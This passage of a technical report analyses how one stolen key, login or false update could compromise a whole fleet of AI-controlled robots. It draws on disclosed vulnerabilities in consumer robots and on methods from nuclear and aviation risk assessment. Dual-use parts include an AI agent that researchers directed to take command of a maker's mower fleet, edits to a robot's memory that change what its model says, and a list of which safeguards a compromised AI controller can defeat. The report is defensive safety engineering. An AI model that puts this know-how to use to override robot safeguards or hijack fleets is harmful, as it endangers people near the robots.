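The update server has a separate row because the signature limits what an intruder there can do. Without the signing key, the intruder can hold back updates or send old ones that have known flaws. Some robots don't have this protection. Kaspersky's *Vulnerabilities in a toy robot permitting snooping. Seriously* describes a toy that installed unsigned update packages, so anyone who took over the server could in theory have controlled every unit. The toy's developers fixed the flaw. *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by the security firm IOActive,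 reports a similar weakness in a window-cleaning robot, which accepted new firmware without checking where it came from.

A supplier's library reaches the robots only when the maker builds it into an update, so the maker can test it first. A supplier that sends updates directly to the machines needs its own row. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent updates directly to its customers' computers, and a faulty file crashed millions of Windows machines in July 2024.

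The row for the remote-support login is the hardest to fill in. A staff member is supposed to help one robot at a time, and that limit will probably be in the design documents. But the cloud service may not enforce it, in which case the same login would also work for the other 4,999 robots. Several robot makers had to correct this flaw in 2026.

### Logins that worked on other people's robots

In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding tool to write an app for steering his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. Thousands of vacuums belonging to other people also responded. They all shared DJI's message server, which passes data and commands between the robots and their owners' phones. The server checked that Azdoufal was a genuine customer but, according to DroneXL (2026), did not limit which devices a customer could access. DJI had encrypted the connection, which kept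 out eavesdroppers but did not restrict someone who had logged in.

In a demonstration described in The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, Azdoufal's laptop in Barcelona catalogued about 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries within nine minutes. The total was more than 10,000 including DJI's home power stations, which used the same servers. An assessor who listed only the vacuum's connections might have missed the power stations.

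The reporter saw the laptop produce a correct floor plan of a colleague's home. Azdoufal said he could also drive other people's vacuums and had tried this with a friend. He couldn't show it because DJI had blocked that kind of access by the day of the demonstration. There is therefore good evidence that he could read data from thousands of robots, but only his own account that he could move them.

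DJI repaired the servers with patches on 8 and 10 February, according to its statement in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026), and owners didn't have to do anything. The first patch had not reached every server. About half an hour after DJI told The Verge that it had resolved the problem, thousands of robots were still reporting to Azdoufal. DroneXL noted that at least one other flaw was still open on 17 February. DJI states in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found no evidence of misuse of customers' data and that the Romo holds three security certifications. Finding these flaws in a certified product is a good reason not to fill in the list from certificates.

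Shark's robot vacuums had a similar flaw that exposed far more machines. Each vacuum identified itself to Amazon's cloud with a certificate, but SharkNinja, the maker, had never restricted each certificate to its own vacuum, Tom's Hardware reported. Over 24 hours, a researcher who goes by tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one of Amazon's cloud regions. About 674,000 vacuums responded to a test of the command function, according to Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*. The researcher used one vacuum's certificate to take control of only one other, and had bought both, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). SharkNinja fixed the flaw in its cloud on 20 July.

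An inventory of shared keys would have missed both flaws, because Azdoufal's login belonged to him and the Shark certificate belonged to one vacuum. In each case, the robots shared a server that accepted one customer's credentials for everybody's robots. The list therefore has to include the rules a server uses to decide who may command which robots, as well as the keys and passwords.

### Yarbo's mowers

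Yarbo sells garden robots that weigh about 200 pounds (90 kilograms) and can carry mower blades. In May 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris published flaws that, by his account, let him control every Yarbo robot. He was tracking more than 11,000 of them worldwide.

The evidence that someone could move the robots remotely is much stronger here than for the DJI vacuums. In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, Hollister (2026) describes watching Makris steer a mower in New York State from Germany. Hollister then lay down in front of another mower, with its owner's permission. Makris drove it in reverse, with the blades off, onto Hollister's chest before moving it away. Makris also said that an attacker could remotely release the emergency stop after someone pressed it, but Hollister does not describe a test of this. Makris did not move thousands of mowers at once, but it is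 fairly safe to infer that he could have, since the same access worked for any mower.

Yarbo's fleet would have filled several rows of the list:

- The phone app contained a login that was identical for all users and all devices, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-10557 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws.
- The cloud service did not check which robot a user was entitled to command.
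- Every robot had a remote-support connection that its owner could not permanently remove.
- The firmware had the same administrator password on every robot, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7414* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity agency, records. Hollister reports that if an owner changed the password, the next update changed it back.

Removing only the common login would not have made the fleet safe. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-7368 Detail* (2026), the cloud service did not check permissions for each robot, so any single valid login could still have reached all of them. Each row needs its own repair, and the assessor has to count the reach again after every repair.

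Yarbo's customer support at first described the remote connection as safe. Co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann accepted the report's core findings in a later statement (Yarbo, 2026). The company switched off the remote-support connections and reset the administrator passwords. In a further update, Yarbo announced that it had given each robot its own credentials and limited users to robots they own or have permission to use. CISA's *ICSA-26-162-01* (2026), an 11 June advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, mentions no known attacks that used the flaws.

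Hookii's lawn mowers also shared a login. IOActive and the robot security firm Alias Robotics gave an AI agent access to one mower. The agent used that access to reach the maker's message server, where it found 267 connected robots and confirmed that it could command any of them. People guided the agent, particularly once it reached the maker's cloud. IOActive's researcher estimates that this work would have taken a team days in 2017. If that is right, makers can no longer assume that attackers need rare expertise to discover what a fleet shares.

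### Memory and instructions as shared elements

Energize Lab makes Eiliko, a talking desktop companion robot. In October 2026 Azdoufal again had access, this time to 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the company's whole active fleet of 68,000 robots. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises The Verge's investigation.

Azdoufal edited the memory of one reporter's robot and changed how its model answered. The robot began calling the reporter Martha, told a false story about a car crash that had killed both parents, and insisted that the earth is flat. In a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. Some of its safeguards still worked, such as warning against getting into a stranger's car.

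The reporter saw these changes on one robot. Azdoufal said that an attacker could make them on all 68,000 at once, but nobody has demonstrated this. TechSpot describes changes to the robot's speech but no control over its movements. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure and has not confirmed a fix.

The talking desk robot behaved differently because somebody had edited text and data that its model reads, and a warehouse arm's model could easily rely on shared text and data too. Someone could make such a change without a false update or new model weights. Suppose the example fleet's AI model read a common file of site rules, such as "wait until people have left the aisle". Anyone able to edit that file could influence how 5,000 robots move, and the robots' check of the maker's signature might not cover it. The file should have its own row, as should any memory that robots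 pool to learn from each other.

### Spread from robot to robot

A compromise can also spread from robot to robot without a server. In September 2025 Makris and another researcher, Kevin Finisterre, disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up function of several models from the Chinese maker Unitree, including the Go2 robot dog and the G1 humanoid. The robots all shared one encryption key, which gave anyone within radio range a way to take full control of a robot's computer. The researchers warned that a compromised robot could do the same to others nearby. Nobody could say how many robots an attack could reach, because that depended on how many were close together. Later that month Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out.

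In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published new flaws in the G1 EDU, the version for research and teaching. This time each robot had its own key material, but Unitree's cloud service would give that material to any customer without checking who owned the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The individual keys, though a sensible remedy for a common key, mainly moved the shared element from the robot to the cloud.

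Laflamme gained full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement. He tested the spread on only two robots in one room, so any wider spread is an inference. Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud service in July, before Laflamme published, and he has confirmed that this breaks the attack chain he demonstrated. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released new firmware on 1 September, but Laflamme has not tested it.

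Ecovacs robot vacuums and mowers had a similar weakness. According to GCVE's *ECOVACS lawnmowers and vacuums static BLE GATT encryption key*, they all used the same fixed Bluetooth key, but an attacker had to be within Bluetooth range to use it.

If the robots in the example fleet had such a flaw, and each compromised robot compromised another within radio range every ten minutes, the number affected would grow from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and then all 25 in 50 minutes. It would probably take somewhat longer in practice, because more and more of the robots nearby would already be compromised.

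After that, the spread would stop at that warehouse unless something carried it to another site. A central workshop could spread it this way. If the maker repairs one robot in fifty there each year, 100 robots return from it to as many as 100 warehouses, which hold 2,500 robots in total. A technician's tablet that connects to robots at many sites could have the same effect. The entry of 25 for robot-to-robot radio is therefore correct only for the first few hours or days. This route is still much slower than a false update, and the maker would have a realistic chance of noticing the problem before it affected half the fleet.

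### From consumer products to warehouses

Most of these robots are consumer products, and none of the cases involved a warehouse or factory fleet. There are no known reports of mass injury from any of them. Researchers found the flaws and mostly tested them on their own robots or with the owner's consent. One exception was in 2024, when hackers took over some Ecovacs vacuums and used them to chase pets and shout racist abuse, according to The Verge.

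The cases are also weak evidence of how common such flaws are. A researcher can buy a $2,000 vacuum but not 25 warehouse robots with a fleet manager, so consumer products are probably overrepresented in public reports. Industrial buyers may demand separate networks and better access control, but professional robots can have flaws too. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces use. Anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi network could steer it without a login, and INCIBE knew of no fix. That flaw exposed individual robots rather than a whole fleet.

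A database launched on 2 December 2026 by the Robotic Hacking Community, a group connected with the hacker conference DEF CON, gives a broader but still incomplete picture. Of its 255 records specific to robots, 167 describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a login or a mistake by the user. Only 127 have confirmed evidence of a fix. The group judges that 81 could seriously affect physical safety. These are counts of published flaws, so they don't show what share of robots is vulnerable, and Modern Robotics & A.I. does not report how many of the flaws reach a whole fleet.

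An attacker may not be able to command every robot within reach at once, because some are switched off or offline at any moment and others may lack the function the attacker needs. Nobody in these cases made thousands of robots move at the same time. In Shark's case, only about 45% of the serial numbers that tokay0 saw responded to the command test. At that rate, about 2,250 of the 5,000 robots in the example fleet would respond. But an assessor shouldn't enter the lower figure, because an attacker who keeps access for a week can wait for most of the others to connect.

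### Testing the numbers

A maker can check much of the reach column with two of its own robots. The maker uses the credentials of one robot, or of that robot's owner, to request data from the other robot and then to send it a harmless command. If the server refuses both requests, the intended reach of one robot is plausible. If it accepts either, the entry should be 5,000 until someone finds out why. This test would probably have exposed the flaws at DJI, Shark and Yarbo before the products went on sale.

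The maker has to run the test on every server and in every region, because DJI's first patch missed some of its servers. It also has to repeat the test after each update, because updates to Yarbo's mowers restored a password that owners had changed. In the example fleet, the test matters most for the remote-support login row. Until the test shows that the cloud service limits each login to one robot, the assessor should delete the "1" in that row and leave the 5,000.

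## Estimating the harm when many robots are compromised together

The list of shared elements shows how many robots one stolen key or login can affect. The next step is to estimate how much harm those robots could do together. Engineers often multiply a failure rate by hours of operation, but this average doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once.

### Three failures a year or 4,000 at once

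Suppose the monitored speed limit on each robot in the example fleet fails dangerously once in ten million hours on average (10⁻⁷ per hour), the best rate within PL d. Together, the robots run for 30 million hours a year, so the fleet has an average of three such failures a year.

These failures almost never coincide. With all 5,000 robots running, the chance of a failure somewhere in the fleet in a given hour is 5,000 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.0005. The chance of two or more is about 0.0005² / 2, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. If all the robots ran during the same 6,000 hours of the year, two or more would lose their speed limits in the same hour about 0.00075 times a year, or about once in 1,300 years.

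Now suppose the speed limits never fail at random, but a false update could disable them on 4,000 robots before anyone stops it. If the probability of this compromise is also 0.00075 a year, the average is again three failures a year (0.00075 × 4,000 = 3).

| | Random failures | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of a year without any | 5% | 99.925% |
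| Chance of 100 or more in a year | practically zero | 0.075% |
| Failures in the worst hour of about 1,300 years | 2 | 4,000 |

The fleet that faces the compromise would probably look safer in practice, because it has a 98.5% chance of going 20 years without a failure, while the other fleet would have had about 60 failures in that time.

### From failures to injuries

A failed speed limit causes an injury only if the robot goes too fast and someone is in its way before a technician finds the fault. If one random failure in a hundred leads to an injury, the fleet's three failures a year cause an average of 0.03 injuries a year, or about one every 33 years.

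That ratio can be much worse in a compromise, because an attacker who also controls the AI model can aim the robots at people. If one robot in ten has somebody within reach at a busy hour, the 4,000 robots could strike 400 people almost at once. Averaged over the years, this is 0.00075 × 400 = 0.3 injuries a year, ten times as many as from random failures, although the average number of failures is the same. If the attacker only disabled the speed limits and the AI model kept driving carefully, a better guess would be one injury per hundred failures, or 40 injuries spread over the time it took to repair the robots.

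People injured at the same time also compete for the same help. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency drew this lesson from the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant, noting in *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* (2021) that simultaneous accidents at one site can strain shared equipment and the resources for emergency response.

For the example fleet, the strain on hospitals depends on where the warehouses are. If the 400 injuries are spread evenly, each warehouse has two, which most local ambulance services could handle. But if 30 of the warehouses surround one city, its hospitals would receive 60 injured people within the hour. An assessor should therefore add up the injuries by region as well as for the whole fleet. Every affected warehouse would also be calling the maker's support staff at the same time, and ambulance crews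 may have to wait outside until somebody has stopped the robots.

Lost services grow in a similar way. When one warehouse closes, the other 199 can take over its orders with about 0.5% more work each. But the 4,000 robots could be all the robots in 160 warehouses. If those warehouses closed, the remaining 40 would have to do five times their normal work. If the warehouses supply medicines, the closures could also harm people who have never been near a robot.

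Harm that only a group of robots can cause, such as trapping people by blocking every exit, needs a separate entry. An assessor who multiplies the injuries from one robot by a fleet size of 4,000 will miss it.

### The beta factor

Safety engineers already have a way to account for shared causes of failure inside one machine. Suppose a robot has two independent circuits, or channels, and either can stop the arm, so the arm is unprotected only if both fail. In each channel, dangerous failures that the self-tests miss occur at a rate λ of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the robot runs for 120,000 hours in 20 years.

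Over those 20 years, the chance that a given channel has already failed unnoticed rises from zero to 0.012, and averages 0.006. The other channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Since either channel can fail first, the robot loses both at a rate of 2 × 0.006 × 10⁻⁷, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The second channel appears to make the stop function more than 80 times as reliable.

But this calculation leaves out common cause failures. The beta factor (β) is the fraction of a channel's failures that also disable the other channel in this way. With T for the running time, the rate at which both channels are lost is approximately

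(1 − β)² λ² T + βλ

The first term covers separate failures and the second covers common causes. With a β of 2%, the terms are about 1.15 × 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁹, for a total of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Common causes account for most of the remaining risk, even though they cause only one failure in fifty. Making the channels ten times as reliable would reduce the first term by a factor of 100 but the second only by a factor of ten. *When Two Isn't Better Than One*, from the chipmaker Analog Devices, calls βλ the minimum failure rate such a design can achieve and points out that testing the channels more often does not lower it.

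The fuller formulas in IEC 61508-6, reproduced in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), also distinguish failures that the self-tests detect from those they miss. According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, the standard gives a β of 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment such as sensors. ISO 13849-1 sets β at 2% in its simplified procedure, but formulas that ISO published in March 2026 allow other values.

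Applying the 2% to the whole fleet gives a meaningless figure. Each robot's speed limit fails 0.0006 times a year (10⁻⁷ × 6,000 hours), and 2% of that is 0.000012, which would mean that all 5,000 robots lose their speed limits together about once in 83,000 years. By this method, if the maker bought sensors that were ten times as reliable, the calculated risk of a false update would also fall by a factor of ten, although better sensors do not protect a signing key.

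The definitions don't fit either. IEC 61508, as quoted in Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, defines a common cause failure as one that affects separate channels of one system and makes that system fail. Robots in different warehouses are not channels of one system, because none of them takes over when another fails. The title of IEC's annex on estimating β limits the method to hardware-related causes. ISO likewise leaves systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or production, out of its calculation. IFA (2017), a German institute for occupational safety, counts software faults among these.

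This boundary is not perfectly sharp. A reader of the Analog Devices article objected that β covers some systematic errors, since the checklist for estimating it includes questions about design reviews. Even so, β does not measure how often somebody will attack. An attacker who knows that two channels run the same program will look for a flaw that defeats both, so the fraction of shared failures in past accidents is a poor guide to whether the next attack will defeat both.

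### What a clean record proves

If robots share a model, the millions of accident-free hours that makers often cite are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

Suppose the maker tests all 5,000 robots with a dummy that steps into the aisle, and none of them hits it. If the results were independent, the maker could be 95% confident that the failure rate in this test is below 0.06%. But the robots run the same model, so if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too. The correlation ρ measures this dependence, from 0 if the results are independent to 1 if all the robots must give the same result.

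The average of n correlated results varies more from one test to another than the average of n independent ones, by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Statisticians therefore divide by this factor to get the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 5,000 robots and a correlation of 0.1, this gives 5,000 / 500.9, or about 10.

| Correlation | Effective number of trials | Failure rates that a clean test rules out (95% confidence) |
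|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | above 0.06% |
| 0.001 | 833 | above 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 98 | above 3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | above 26% |
| 1 | 1 | above 95% |

Adding more robots hardly helps, because with a correlation of 0.1, even a million of them count as only 10 independent trials. The last column is approximate, because the exact limits depend on how the shared fault works. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. A maker could estimate the real value from the way failures cluster, but only if some failures have been recorded.

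The clean record is still good evidence about worn parts and loose cables, which differ from robot to robot. It is stronger evidence if the robots have met many different situations, since running 5,000 copies of a model on the same scene is close to repeating one test. It is almost no evidence against a hidden trigger in the model's weights unless one of the tests happened to contain the trigger.

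In estimating the probability that a signing key is stolen, the whole fleet counts as only one trial a year. Ten years without a theft would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly probability of up to 26%. To show that the yearly probability is below 0.00075, the maker would need about 4,000 years without a theft. Pooling the records of 100 similar companies would shorten this to 40 years, but by then the keys, the software and the attackers would all have changed.

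### Two reactors on one site

Nuclear engineers used to assess mostly one reactor at a time, much as robot makers assess one robot. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi (Miura, Soga and Higo, 2024, *Proposal of an evaluation framework for seismic level 1 multi-unit PRA*). The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, then published what it calls the first attempt to extend the single-reactor method to several reactors, including a set of risk measures for a whole site. Its *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023) later gave a detailed methodology and practical examples.

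*NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026), by two members of the US nuclear regulator's staff, reports results for a real site with two nearly identical reactors. The project team started from the existing assessment of one reactor and first looked for events that could hit both, such as an earthquake or the loss of grid power. For those events, it then searched for other connections, including shared equipment, identical components, common procedures and accidents that spread from one reactor to the other.

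The team then gave each connection a coupling factor C, the chance that a failure at one reactor also occurs at the other. It used 0.2 for most common cause failures and 1 for some very large groups of identical components. If p is the chance that the same event would damage the second reactor independently, that reactor's total chance of damage is C + p − Cp. With C = 0.2 and p = 0.001, the total is 0.2008, and nearly all of it comes from the connection.

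The assessment estimated the frequency of core damage at one reactor as 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per year of operation, and at both as 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, about a tenth of that. If the reactors were independent, the chance of damage to both in the same year would be (1.25 × 10⁻⁴)², or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. The connections between the reactors therefore make a double accident about 800 times more likely, although they share few physical resources.

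Earthquakes cause more than half of the accidents that damage both reactor cores. Grid failures that affect both reactors are much more common, at about one in 160 years, but only about one in 6,000 of them would damage both cores, compared with 94% of earthquakes in one of the strongest classes. A rare event can therefore matter more than a frequent one if it is much more likely to make units fail together. This is a good reason to keep a false update on the list even if it seems improbable.

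An assessor could use the same steps for a fleet, taking the common events from the list of shared elements and using the share of robots that go wrong together as the coupling factor. For a false update, that share would be close to 1 among the robots that install it. The method can also account for connections that make accidents less likely. Cooper and Kuritzky note that common training and procedures probably benefit both reactors. Similarly, a common update channel lets a robot maker correct a fault in all its robots.

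The data are the weak point. The team chose cautious coupling factors partly because engineers have seen few common cause failures in large groups of components, and such data are even scarcer for 5,000 robots than for two reactors. Attacks are also harder to model than earthquakes, because geologists can estimate how often strong earthquakes occur, while an attacker can choose to strike when it will do the most damage.

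### Fleet risk and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to calculate risk for whole fleets of airliners after a fault is found in service. The FAA released a draft revision of the TARAM handbook in March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) by MARPA, a trade association for aircraft parts makers.

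The FAA's draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* separates individual risk from fleet risk. Individual risk is a person's chance of fatal injury per flight hour. Engineers calculate fleet risk by multiplying the frequency of the fault by the fleet's remaining flight hours, the chance that the fault leads to an accident, the share of people aboard who would die and, for larger aircraft, the number of people aboard.

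A worked example with an invented airliner shows why both figures are necessary. A part in the entertainment system has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours, or about once in a million hours. The engineer estimates a 0.5% chance that a short circuit leads to a fire and then a crash, in which 68% of the people aboard would die. The risk to an individual passenger is 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, far below the guideline of 10⁻⁷. But 335 aircraft flying 2.1 hours a day for 33 years would have nearly nine more short circuits. Multiplying that number by 0.5% and 68% gives a fleet risk of 0.03, above the guideline of 0.02 for aircraft of this size.

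The best-known use of TARAM concerned the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air aircraft crashed in October 2018 after a faulty sensor caused the flight control software MCAS to push the nose down. Every 737 MAX had this software, so the whole fleet shared the design error. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and completed a TARAM analysis on 3 December. It predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if nobody corrected the software, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. The FAA assumed that the fleet would eventually have 4,800 aircraft and a lifetime of 30 years, and that crews would fail to respond properly in 1 of 100 cases.

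The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, which the agency expected by July 2019. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

A rough calculation shows how the decision could have looked acceptable. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft flying from December to July would accumulate roughly 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the correction would be about 2%. But if one crew in ten had failed to respond, the chance would be about 20%. The committee considered the FAA's assumption about pilots far too optimistic, because one of Boeing's test pilots had reacted too slowly in a simulator.

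The FAA and Boeing defended the process. Steve Dickson, then head of the FAA, said the analysis was meant to help decide how quickly to require a correction, FlightGlobal reported. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's. This defence has some merit, because the FAA did recognise a risk to the whole fleet that an assessment of one flight might have missed. But the FAA was wrong to rely on one uncertain number. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA had no explicit guidance on how to consider uncertainty in the results when making decisions.

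In the 2025 draft, the FAA recommends repeating the calculation with high and low values when an estimate is very uncertain. It also advises engineers not to set every input to its worst value at once, because that could distort decisions. This advice is reasonable for component failures such as faulty capacitors, but an attacker would try to bring about several of the worst values together, by choosing a busy hour and disabling the alarms first.

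TARAM would improve on a single-robot assessment because its formula includes the number of machines. But its result is still an average, with no term for how many failures happen together, so it would give three failures a year for both cases in the first table. The predicted 737 MAX crashes would also have come about two years apart, leaving time to ground the other aircraft after each one, whereas a false update would not leave that time.

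### Assessing harm without attack probabilities

The 0.00075 probability of the false update is invented, and no maker could replace it with a measured one. Some engineers may conclude that assessing attacks is guesswork and that a standard should leave it out.

A decision often doesn't need an exact probability. In the example, random failures of the speed limit cause 0.03 injuries a year, and the compromise injures 400 people at once. The two cause equal harm on average if the compromise happens about once in 13,000 years (a yearly probability of 0.03 / 400). A maker who treats the compromise as the smaller problem has to argue that it is rarer than that. Such a low rate is hard to believe after researchers found ways into the fleets of several consumer robot makers in 2026 alone, even though none of those cases led to mass injury.

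The assessor can also assume that the compromise has happened, without estimating its probability. The US nuclear regulator treats sabotage similarly, specifying the kind of attackers a power plant must be able to resist (the "design basis threat") instead of calculating how often they will come. Aviation rules for large airliners likewise don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

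For the example fleet, the assessor could treat each row in the list of shared elements as a fixed scenario. The figures below assume a busy hour with all robots running, a person within reach of one robot in ten, and no working safety functions.

| Assumed event | Robots affected | People struck |
|---|---|---|
| False update with the maker's signature | 5,000 | 500 |
| The same update, stopped after 4,000 robots | 4,000 | 400 |
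| Remote-support login that works on every robot | 5,000 | 500 |
| Attacker on one warehouse's fleet manager | 25 | 2 or 3 |
| Remote-support login limited to one robot | 1 | 0 or 1 |

The maker or a regulator then decides how much harm one event may cause. If the limit is five people harmed, no single event may affect more than 50 robots, or two warehouses. An engineer can design for the 50-robot limit, and an inspector can check it, without knowing how likely a key is to be stolen.

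Choosing the limit is a political and ethical decision, because the calculation does not determine it. One possible criterion is a societal risk curve, which plots the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths, but using it would again require an estimate of frequency. A strict limit can also delay urgent safety corrections. If the maker updated 50 robots a day, a correction would take 100 days to reach the whole fleet.

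Fixed scenarios can also miss an attack that nobody thought of, and they give an easy attack the same weight as a nearly impossible one. The assessor could rank attacks by difficulty using the security levels from IEC 62443. The ranking is still a judgement, but engineers can test part of it by hiring people to attempt the attacks. Probabilities still make sense for random failures, where reliable data exist.

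The most uncertain entries in the scenario table come from the assumption that no safety function works. An attacker who has compromised the fleet manager can't change the robots' safety settings, so the laser scanners should still prevent most of the two or three injuries. For the false update, the assessor can lower the figure of 500 only after finding out which safety functions the update could disable.

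## Checking which safeguards still work when the AI controller is compromised

The estimate that a false update could injure 500 people assumes that no safety function works. On a well-designed robot, several probably would. To find out which, the assessor supposes that an attacker already controls the AI model and the on-board controller, and asks three questions about each safeguard:

1. Can the compromised element write to the safeguard, by changing its program or settings?
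2. Can it mislead the safeguard's sensors?
3. Can it withhold a signal that the safeguard needs?

If all three answers are no, the safeguard is independent of the compromised element. The third question is easy to overlook. A remote stop command works only if it arrives, so an attacker can defeat it by blocking the network. In many brakes, by contrast, an electric current holds the brake open and springs close it when the current fails, so cutting the signal stops the robot.

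The answers depend on what the attacker controls, so the assessor has to repeat the questions for each shared element on the list.

### From fences to remote stop commands

Nobody can disable a fence over a network, because it has no program or sensors and needs no signal. A gate with an electric lock is less certain to be safe from such an attack, because software may control the lock. Fences help only where people and robots can stay apart. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, every Digit humanoid the company has deployed works behind physical barriers. In the example warehouses, pickers and robots share the aisles, so a fence can protect only places such as the charging area.

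The gearbox that keeps the example robot's arm below 1 metre per second is also independent of the software, but it only limits the arm's speed relative to the base. If the base drives at 2 metres per second while the arm swings forward at full speed, the box moves at 3 metres per second relative to the ground, and the 20 kilograms of arm and box have 90 joules of kinetic energy instead of 10.

The assessor should also confirm that a limit really is mechanical. A torque limit stored in a motor drive is a setting, and an attacker may be able to raise it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure alleged that its humanoids could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. If that is true, the hardware alone doesn't limit these robots to harmless force.

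A hard-wired emergency stop button cuts power to the motors through an electrical circuit, without software. An attacker can't prevent this remotely, but someone has to reach the button, which is difficult if the robot is driving at people. Other stop buttons only send a signal to the main computer, and they can look the same from the outside. If Makris is right that an attacker could remotely release the emergency stop on Yarbo's mowers, software could override that button.

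Wireless stop buttons can also be safe if the robot stops whenever it loses the radio signal. Jamming the radio then stops the robot rather than keeping it moving. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a handheld device of this general kind that will let a supervisor stop a Digit robot.

Safety-rated controllers take the most work to assess, because two robots that look identical may differ in how their controllers get software and data. A controller may accept updates over the network or only through a cable, and it may rely on data from the main computer. For example, the scanner may monitor a larger area when the robot drives faster, based on the speed the main computer reports. An attacker who controls that computer can report a low speed while driving fast, so the scanner monitors too small an area. A controller that measures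 speed with its own wheel sensors would not have this weakness.

One safeguard may also depend on another. If the example robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs half a metre to stop from 1 metre per second, but 2 metres from twice that speed. A scanner that triggers the brakes when a person is 1 metre away therefore prevents a collision only while the speed limit works. If an attacker raises the limit to 2 metres per second, the scanner still triggers the brakes, but the robot hits the person at about 1.4 metres per second.

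The remaining safeguards on the robot are ordinary software. Anyone who can replace the main computer's program can change or remove a speed limit set in it. A geofence, a boundary on the map that the robot is not supposed to cross, depends on the program, the map and the robot's estimate of its position. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, note that false satellite signals can corrupt that estimate outdoors. A remote stop command usually goes only as far as the main computer, which may ignore it if compromised.

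These software measures are still worth having because they can prevent accidents in normal operation and may keep working if the attacker controls only the fleet manager. But an assessor can't count on them against a false update.

### Two designs for the example robot

Suppose the maker can build the example robot to either of two designs. Both have the same gearbox and scanner, and a stop button wired directly to the motors' power supply. In the separate design, the safety-rated controller reads its own sensors, and a technician can change its software only with a cable and a key switch at the robot. In the shared design, that software comes from the same server as the AI model and carries the same signature.

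The table shows what would still work after a false update with a genuine signature.

| Safeguard | Separate design | Shared design |
|---|---|---|
| Fence around the charging area | Works | Works |
| Gearbox that limits the arm's speed | Works | Works |
| Stop button wired to the motor power | Works if somebody can reach it | Works if somebody can reach it |
| Scanner that stops the robot near people | Works for people it can detect | Fails, because the update can switch it off |
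| Monitored limit on driving speed | Works | Fails, because the update can raise it |
| Speed limit in the main computer | Fails | Fails |
| Geofence | Fails | Fails |
| Remote stop command | Fails | Fails |

The designs differ in only two rows, but the scanner and the monitored speed limit provide most of the protection in the aisles. With the shared design, the estimate stays at 500 people struck, although the gearbox would weaken some of the blows.

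With the separate design, random failures add almost nothing to the harm. Suppose each scanner stop fails dangerously once in a million hours and a daily test finds the fault after 12 hours on average. The chance that a given scanner is out of order when the attack begins is then 12 in a million, so the expected number of injuries across the fleet is 500 × 0.000012 = 0.006.

The scanner's blind spots are a far greater danger. It may scan only a flat plane near the floor and miss somebody on a ladder or leaning out from a shelf. If one in twenty of the people within the robots' reach is in a blind spot, the robots could still strike 25. To meet the limit of five people harmed, the maker would have to reduce that share to one in a hundred or limit how many robots one update can reach.

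The separate design slows safety corrections. If a technician needs 15 minutes per robot, changing the safety software on all 5,000 takes 1,250 hours, or about three weeks for ten technicians, not counting travel. This delay is a disadvantage if the safety software itself has a dangerous fault. A maker could reduce it by sending safety updates from a second server with its own signing key and having warehouse staff turn the key switch on each robot, but that server would be another shared element to protect.

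### The case for existing practice

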